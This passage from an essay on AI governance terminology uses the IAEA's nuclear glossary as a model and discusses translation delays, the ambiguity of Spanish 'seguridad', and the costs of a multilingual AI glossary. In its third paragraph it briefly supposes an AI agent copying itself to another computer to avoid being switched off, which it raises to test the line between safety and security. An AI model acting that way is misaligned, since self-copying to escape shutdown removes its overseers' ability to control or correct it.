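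*Física* is also outdated, since nuclear security now includes computer security. The agency acknowledges that several terms still need harmonising, especially in security, and warns people who draft national laws that binding treaties may use the words differently. Translation is also slow, and an AI glossary translated at the same pace would be out of date by the time it appeared. The French version of the 2018 glossary came out in 2021, and the Spanish and French versions of the 2022 edition came out in early 2024.

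### What would carry over to AI

The agency's method would suit AI better than its vocabulary. One body defines each English term and translators choose a single equivalent in each language, with a note on where the rule fails. *Seguridad física de la IA* would make most people think of guards at a data centre, so Spanish would need another adjective. One would be worth finding, because when the UN's advisers warn in Spanish of a race to the bottom in "seguridad y derechos" (*seguridad* and rights), only the context suggests that they mean safety rather than security.

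The distinction between safety and security is harder to borrow from the nuclear field. A nuclear failure counts as a security matter if a person acted intentionally and without authority. But an AI agent, unlike a reactor, might copy itself to another computer to avoid being switched off. This looks like a safety failure because no person has attacked anything, yet the people best equipped to stop it would be those who deal with intruders. Whoever writes an AI glossary would have to decide where such cases belong, because translation couldn't settle that.

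They would also need an institution, since AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. Bergamini's draft suggests a multilateral body that could define "un langage commun" (a common language), along with standards and a regulatory framework. Setting one up could take years, but the UN panel or the institutes' network could publish a short glossary much sooner. The network could also include Japanese and Korean, which the UN would probably leave out.

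The cost would be small. Suppose the glossary has 60 terms, and that a translator and two specialists each spend three hours on every term in eight languages other than English:

60 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 4,320 hours

At 1,600 hours a year, that is a little under three years of one person's work. Keeping the glossary current would probably take more work over time, because AI terms change faster than nuclear ones.

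Drafting in several languages at once would expose problems before anyone signs. Canadian drafters do this with federal laws, writing the English and French versions side by side. A Spanish drafter who has to choose between *control* and a more precise phrase will ask what the English means, and the delegations may discover that they never agreed. The main drawback is that this slows the talks and can undo a useful compromise. The Geneva experts have only two years and need consensus, so they could draft this way only for the sentences on what a commander must do and leave the preamble vague.

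Translating foresight reports is cheaper still. Assuming a rate of €0.20 a word, a 60,000-word report costs €12,000 to translate, and a specialist's check might double that. AI can produce the first draft for much less, but a specialist still needs to check it. Translators should start with the chapters that contain the arguments, because summaries often leave out the reasons for a conclusion. The joint tests show that translated work can find users. The tests included 48 prompts from AnswerCarefully, a dataset developed at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, which the institutes could use because it was available in other languages.

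None of these remedies would change when Spain's advisers expect human-level AI, or make Korean developers more supportive of limits on their work. The United States and Russia would still oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Better translation might even create a few disputes, if two governments discovered that they had agreed only because they read a word differently. But they could at least deal with the disagreement while they were still drafting the text.
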